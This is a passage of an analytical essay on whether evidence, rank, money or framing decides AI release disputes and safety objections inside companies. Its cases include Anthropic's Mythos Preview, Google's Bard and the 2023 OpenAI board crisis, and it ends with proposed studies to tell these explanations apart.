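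In April, Anthropic withheld a model until it could show that release was safe, but in June it wanted the government to show that its model was dangerous. The two positions are consistent if the new safeguards worked as well as Anthropic's tests indicated. But officials had heard for two months how dangerous such models were, so they had some reason to act on a small sign of trouble.

The government lifted the restrictions on June 30. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic agreed to let federal authorities test future models before release, and to work with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity. An agreed scale would give Anthropic and the government less to argue about the next time someone finds a jailbreak. In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access, which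 security professionals can apply for.

### Objecting without rank

The press never reports most objections to a release, so interviews with the staff who raise them are the best available evidence about what happens. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked on AI ethics at technology companies and four of whom worked in machine learning without that focus. Colleagues were usually friendly to the ethics staff until a recommendation threatened a launch date. One interviewee said that being "very loud" about slowing a product down was risky. Another had quit because he expected to discover a problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it.

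These employees also faced a heavy burden of proof. At a company that earned money from users' attention, an intern had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He never saw anyone produce such proof, so the feature stayed as it was.

Some interviewees tried frame realignment. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams "make a better product." This can work when the remedy is to improve the product, but it is much less useful to someone who thinks the company should not release the product at all.

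For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019, when far fewer companies had responsible AI teams. Eleven of them volunteered for this work on top of their official jobs. Several said colleagues listened to their concerns because of the interviewees' own seniority. One data scientist had seen ethical problems but had trouble getting concerns about them past managers, and said more senior people made the decisions.

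Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 groups of four to six people discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups recommended a veto that people at many levels could use, from ordinary employees to board members, and that nobody could overrule for other reasons. The participants had chosen to attend a session on responsible AI, and the workshop could not test how such a veto would work at a real company.

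Red teamers, who attack a product to find its weaknesses, have the kind of evidence that ethics staff often lack. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming or were close to it, including five university researchers. Testing usually began after developers had built the software, and sometimes just before release, when fixing any serious problem would be expensive.

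One red teamer testing an AI weather prediction system found with colleagues that they could get into it and pause its sensors. Their leaders were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks. Another red teamer recalled that on the fifth day of a test, his boss hinted that they should let the defending team win to avoid trouble later. In one government project, six junior red teamers faced 17 senior engineers.

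Being able to switch off a sensor is about as strong a proof as a red team can offer, but if this account is accurate, it made managers angrier at the red team instead of more worried about the system. The account is one person's memory, and more than half of Ren and colleagues' participants had been red teaming for less than a year. Many people declined to speak to Ali and colleagues because of confidentiality agreements. None of these studies measures how often objections succeed.

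### Evidence, alternatives and rank

The three release decisions can be compared on the same points.

| | GPT-2 | Bard | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted to hold back | OpenAI's leaders | Two reviewers and other staff | Anthropic's leaders |
| Who decided | OpenAI's leaders | Google's senior leaders | Anthropic's leaders |
| Evidence | Samples of text | Wrong and dangerous answers | Repaired flaws and outside tests |
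| Rival description | Publicity | An experiment | Marketing |
| Alternative to full release | Smaller versions | A limited launch with disclaimers | Access for selected defenders |
| Result | Full release after nine months | Launch as planned | Public version with safeguards after nine weeks |

Checkable evidence did not decide these cases. OpenAI held GPT-2 back for most of a year based on its researchers' predictions about what strangers might do with fluent text. Google launched Bard within weeks of warnings from employees who had reviewed it, even though anyone at the company could reproduce its bad answers.

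The outcome followed rank in all three cases. The company held a model back when its leaders wanted to, but not when only their subordinates did. This is partly true by definition, since leaders have the power to decide. It also leaves out how the leaders formed their opinions. Anthropic's researchers may have persuaded executives who had planned an ordinary release, in which case evidence strongly influenced the decision before anyone outside the company could see it. The public record doesn't show whether that happened.

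A constructive alternative helps whoever proposes it. Anthropic's partners received a powerful tool and time to repair their software, so they had good reasons to support the restriction. At Google, the side that wanted to launch proposed the alternative. Approving a limited experiment let senior leaders say they had taken the risks seriously and still release Bard on time. The reviewers might have countered with a narrower launch, such as one where Bard declined questions about flying, diving and medicine. Neither newspaper account says whether they tried.

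Evidence had a clearer effect on people the company had no authority over. Critics of GPT-2 and Mythos made nearly the same accusation of marketing, so publishing evidence did not prevent it. But Anthropic's claims were specific enough for Epoch AI to confirm one and question another, whereas in February 2019 critics of GPT-2 could do little more than argue about OpenAI's motives.

The government's order in June supports the same distinction. Officials showed Anthropic very little evidence. Anthropic obeyed within hours because it had to, but it told the public that the order was a mistake.

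The three famous cases differed in more than rank, so they cannot show how much rank mattered. For instance, Google was trying to catch up with a rival's popular product when it launched Bard, while OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019. The most useful additional case would be one in which junior reviewers with strong evidence stopped a launch their leaders wanted. If Google's two reviewers had held the veto that Rakova and colleagues' workshop groups proposed, Gennai could still have disputed their assessment, but editing it would not have been enough to launch Bard.

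## How much framing decides, next to money and power

At OpenAI in 2019, and later at Google and Anthropic, the highest-ranking people decided whether to release a model. OpenAI's directors also had the highest rank in their company when they dismissed its CEO in November 2023, but they lost within days. They faced employees with a lot of money at stake and an investor that was ready to hire all of those employees. Those two facts might explain the result even without the directors' poor explanation of the dismissal and their opponents' vivid word for it, "coup."

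### The share sale

OpenAI is a private company, so its employees can sell their shares only when someone arranges a sale. When the board dismissed Altman, investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. According to HRKatha, a human resources trade publication, that was about three times the valuation in April.

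Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the sale was now in doubt. On Monday Fortune (2023) wrote that the investors had not yet wired the money and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. The sale resumed after he returned. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more.

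If about 770 employees had sold the whole $1 billion in stock, they would have received an average of $1.3 million each. Some of the stock belonged to other investors, and long-serving employees must have held far more than new ones, so the average is a poor guide to any one person's share. It does show that many who signed the staff letter could have had years of pay at stake.

### Microsoft's offer

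The sale gave employees a reason to want Altman back. Microsoft's offer made their threat to quit believable, because quitting could otherwise have cost them a great deal.

GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reconstructed the weekend from more than 200 documents from Musk's lawsuit. Satya Nadella texted Altman on Saturday morning that he had "one idea," and by evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary to house Altman's team. Microsoft estimated that absorbing OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion, enough to match their pay and the shares they had not yet earned. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key colleagues. Fortune (2023) reported that Salesforce's chief executive also offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned.

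Suppose an employee expects $1 million from the sale if Altman returns, $200,000 from staying at OpenAI without him, and $100,000 from quitting for an ordinary job. The employee wants Altman back but would not quit over it, so directors who know this can ignore a threat to quit. If Microsoft then promises a job worth $700,000, quitting becomes better than staying without Altman, and the directors have to take the threat seriously, even though the employee would still prefer Altman's return. These figures are invented, but an employee facing similar ones could make the same choices without having an opinion about whether Altman lied.

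Toner's testimony supports this account. *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Toner said the offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus for us." She said it made the threats of a mass departure much more credible and gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back.

Microsoft also had power over OpenAI's computing, because in 2019 it had secured exclusive rights to be OpenAI's cloud provider, along with a license to its technology. Windows Central quotes Nadella saying that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "the data, IP rights, and all the capability." None of the messages GeekWire describes contains a threat to cut off OpenAI's computing. But if the directors had held out, they could have ended up with a nearly empty laboratory that rented its machines from Microsoft, where its former employees would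 be working. OpenAI's executives predicted something similar when they told the board that the company would be destroyed without Altman.

Nadella and his colleagues then vetted candidates for the new board by text message. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, responded to one name with "Strong strong no." Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety." The Scientific American opinion article *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* concluded that venture capitalists and Microsoft now controlled OpenAI.

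Microsoft did not fully control the outcome. Its president called Lawrence Summers "too risky," but Summers still joined OpenAI's board. Adam D'Angelo kept his board seat, and Sam Altman did not immediately regain his. The court documents may also overstate Microsoft's influence, because Musk's lawyers chose which ones to file and Musk was accusing Microsoft of helping to engineer a takeover.

### Whether a better explanation would have helped

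Nadella's behavior is the best evidence that a better explanation would have mattered. The directors did not consult him beforehand, and he testified that he could not get clear answers from them afterward, as Courthouse News reported. He guessed that their motive was jealousy and called the board "amateur city." In his deposition he said hiring the staff was "definitely not my preferred thing," but better than losing them to a competitor. If the directors had given him a specific and serious reason on Thursday, he might have waited a few days before backing Altman, leaving employees without a guaranteed job to go to.

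In the letter, the signers complained about the directors' conduct and called them "incapable of overseeing OpenAI," according to FOX Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns*. More than 500 of about 770 employees had signed by the time of that report, and the total later passed 700. Some of the later signers may have been open to persuasion, or they may just have read the letter later. People worried about money also have good reason to write about competence instead.

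Stronger evidence suggests that explaining would not have been enough. Murati eventually heard the directors' reasons, Sutskever had written many of them down, and both signed the letter. Other employees took Altman's side before Microsoft had made a public offer, so the offer cannot have caused their early support, although leading AI researchers knew they could find work elsewhere. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, resigned on Friday night with several other researchers. That weekend Scott told colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees had promised Altman and Brockman their loyalty and said they would resign. Many employees seem to have trusted Altman more than the directors from the start, and a better statement on Friday would have had to overcome that.

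A better explanation would probably have done more to improve the directors' terms than to keep Altman out. If Nadella had stayed neutral for a week, the directors might have secured an outside investigation before deciding whether to reinstate Altman, instead of afterward.

### Kaplan's reply, and the trouble with it

One reply to the argument from money comes from Sarah Kaplan's study of CommCorp. She holds that people have several interests and must interpret a situation before they know which ones it affects. Employees who owned shares could not decide how to respond to the dismissal from that fact alone. Their response also depended on whether they believed that the sale would fail without Altman, that colleagues would really leave, and that the directors had no good reason for acting, and each of these beliefs could be disputed.

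Sutskever's change of side fits this reply. He owned shares both when he voted to dismiss Altman and four days later, when he signed the letter asking for Altman's return. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he says he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity, though he also says that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. His view of what the dismissal would do to the company had changed.

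However, someone who believes in power can explain this equally well. Sutskever learned that the staff were in revolt, and he gave in.

Kaplan's reply can also be stretched to fit any result. If employees with valuable shares sign the letter, she can say they saw the dispute as a threat to their wealth, and if they refuse, that they saw it as a matter of OpenAI's mission. Used this way, her reply doesn't explain why they chose one over the other. The argument from money has the same weakness when its supporters count reputation, friendship and a clear conscience as interests, because then nobody can act against their interests.

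To test either theory, researchers would have to record, before anyone acts, how people interpret a dispute and what each person stands to gain. Kaplan partly did this by sitting in on CommCorp's meetings while the projects were still undecided.

### Criticism from researchers

Robert Benford, who helped develop framing theory, criticized his own field in *An Insider's Critique of the Social Movement Framing Perspective* (1997). He complained that researchers had named many frames but done little systematic testing. They wrote about frames as fixed objects instead of as something people do, paid too much attention to leaders, and treated each movement as if all its members shared one view. They also tended to start with a successful campaign, find the frames its activists had used, and assume that those frames had caused the success.

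His complaint about leaders applies to the OpenAI case, where lawyers have questioned the directors, Altman, Murati and Nadella under oath, but hardly any of the 700 or so people who signed the letter. In *Why did OpenAI employees sign*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter, who admits to having no data, suggests that nobody wanted to be on a short list of people who had not supported the boss.

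*Putting Framing in Perspective* (2014), a review by Joep Cornelissen and Mirjam Werner, found that management scholars use "framing" to mean different things. In research on individuals, it means a structure of knowledge in a person's mind. In research on groups, it means the language a person uses to win others over, and in research on whole industries, a set of assumptions that the field takes for granted.

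This looseness matters when someone claims that the "coup" frame defeated OpenAI's board. The claim could mean that Altman sincerely saw the dismissal as a coup, that his allies used the word to recruit support, or that most employees came to see it that way. An interview with Altman would be evidence of whether he was sincere, and phone records might show what his allies told people, but neither would show what most employees thought.

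### Reasoning from famous cases

People usually study a safety dispute because it ended badly. Suppose engineers raise 200 warnings, 100 worded plainly and 100 vaguely. Managers overrule 60 of each kind, and three of each 60 lead to an accident. An investigator who studies only the six accidents will find three vague warnings and may well blame the vagueness. The full record would show that managers overruled plain warnings just as often.

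Knowing the result also distorts how people read the evidence. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He told some groups different endings and one group none, then asked everyone how likely each ending was. People who had been told an ending tended to rate it as more likely than people who had been told none. "Coup" may seem a brilliant choice of word mainly because Altman returned. If he had not, commentators might now praise the directors for saying so little.

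Interventions that nobody disputes rarely attract attention. Judging by the figures for cord pulls, workers at Toyota's Georgetown plant stopped the line roughly 170 times a week. Very few of those stoppages could have involved a dispute over what kind of act stopping the line was. A collection of famous disputes leaves out such stoppages, so it makes framing look more important to safety than it is.

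### The cases side by side

The cases below have all of these faults, but comparing them can still show which explanations fit badly. The entries on people's ability to leave are rough judgements.

| Case | Decider's formal power | Others' ability to leave | Evidence shown | Reasons given | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger objection | Thiokol's managers could block the launch but gave way | No threat | Photographs, bench tests, mixed flight data | Cold slows the seals | Launched |
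| Columbia images | Mission managers could request them but did not | No threat | Film of the foam strike | Damage unknown | No images |
| Shorter hours at Advent | Directors backed the change | Low | Little | Patient safety, accreditor's rule | Took hold |
| Shorter hours at Bayshore and Calhoun | Directors backed the change | Low | Little | Patient safety, accreditor's rule | Failed |
| Pause on the 737 line | Program head could order it but refused | Pierson left alone | Production figures | Factory under strain | Line kept running |
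| GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview | Leaders wanted to hold back | High, no threat | Text samples; repaired flaws | Misuse | Held back for a time |
| Google and Timnit Gebru | Managers could end her employment | High, petition only | Emails | Resignation, conduct | Departure stood |
| Bard | Leaders wanted to launch | High, no mass threat | Wrong and dangerous answers | Not ready | Launched |
| Altman's removal | Board could dismiss him | Very high, mass threat | None | Lack of candor | Reversed |
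| GPT-4o update | Leaders wanted to launch | High, no threat | Testers' impressions | Felt slightly off | Launched, then withdrawn |
| OpenAI's 2026 halts | Leaders wanted them | High, no mass threat | Incident report | Danger thresholds, research findings | Stood |
| OpenAI's 2026 dismissals | Managers wanted the three out | High, no mass threat | None in public | Mishandled information | Stood |

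In 11 of these 14 cases, the immediate result matched what the people with formal power wanted. This pattern is strong, but it doesn't explain why they wanted that result. Robert Lund of Thiokol had the same formal power when he advised against launching Challenger as when he helped reverse that advice, so something else must have changed his mind.

The pattern does not hold at OpenAI in 2023 or at Bayshore and Calhoun, where formal decisions needed the daily cooperation of people who could withhold it. OpenAI's employees could leave, and the surgical residents, who could not easily leave, could keep working in the old way. Launching a shuttle over the objections of a few engineers requires much less cooperation from them.

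Money and rank don't easily explain why reform succeeded at Advent but failed at Bayshore, since the directors of both hospitals supported nearly the same plan. Kellogg attributes the difference to Advent's supporters having somewhere private to meet. This is the best evidence in the table that something beyond money and formal power affects the outcome, but it concerns how people organized more than how they described the reform.

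The columns for evidence and reasons predict the results poorly. OpenAI gave employees no evidence when its board dismissed Altman, and gave the public none when it dismissed three safety researchers in 2026, yet only the second decision lasted. A chief executive naturally has more support than three researchers do, and employees' financial incentives had also changed. In 2023 a revolt might rescue the share sale. By May 2026 OpenAI was worth $852 billion and expected to sell shares to the public, as Luciano-Adams reported, so a revolt might have cost employees a fortune.

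Having many supporters was not enough either. More than three times as many Google employees signed the petition for Gebru as worked at OpenAI in 2023, but the signers did not threaten to leave together, and Google did not take her back.

### Studies that could separate the explanations

Researchers could list every dismissal of a founder or chief executive at private technology companies over many years, without first looking at how each one ended. They could then pair dismissals at companies of similar size, where employees had similar amounts of money at stake but only one of the two boards gave a specific reason. If boards that give no reason reverse themselves 40 percent of the time, and boards that give one do so 20 percent of the time, researchers would need about 80 dismissals in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Boards with strong evidence are also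 more likely to give reasons, so researchers would have to judge the strength of each board's evidence separately, ideally using people who did not know the outcome.

An outside group that employees trust could survey them regularly, so that it would be ready to survey them again during a dispute, before it ended. At OpenAI, it could have asked 200 randomly chosen employees on the first weekend what they thought of the dismissal, what they believed their colleagues thought, how much they expected from the share sale, and whether they would leave. A sample of that size from 770 people has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. If employees with nothing to sell had signed as readily as those with millions at stake, the sale would look less important. It would count against Kaplan's theory if employees' first interpretations did not help predict who signed, once researchers had accounted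 for their shares.

A company that often halts small projects could experiment with how it explains the halts and whether they reduce bonuses. It would not choose at random which projects to halt, and any reasons it gave would be true. Half the affected teams would get a bare notice and half a specific explanation. Within each half, the company would protect some teams' bonuses from the delay and let the others lose money as usual. Researchers would then count the teams that complied without looking for a way around the halt.

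Suppose 50 percent of teams comply when they get neither an explanation nor a protected bonus, 58 percent when they get only the explanation, and 70 percent when they get only the protected bonus. Money would then matter more than explanation, raising compliance by 20 points rather than 8. If the two worked independently, about 78 percent of teams with both would comply. A much higher figure, such as 90 percent, would mean the explanation changed how people responded to the money, as Kaplan's theory suggests. Results from small halts may not apply to the removal of a chief executive, which happens too rarely at any one company to study by experiment.
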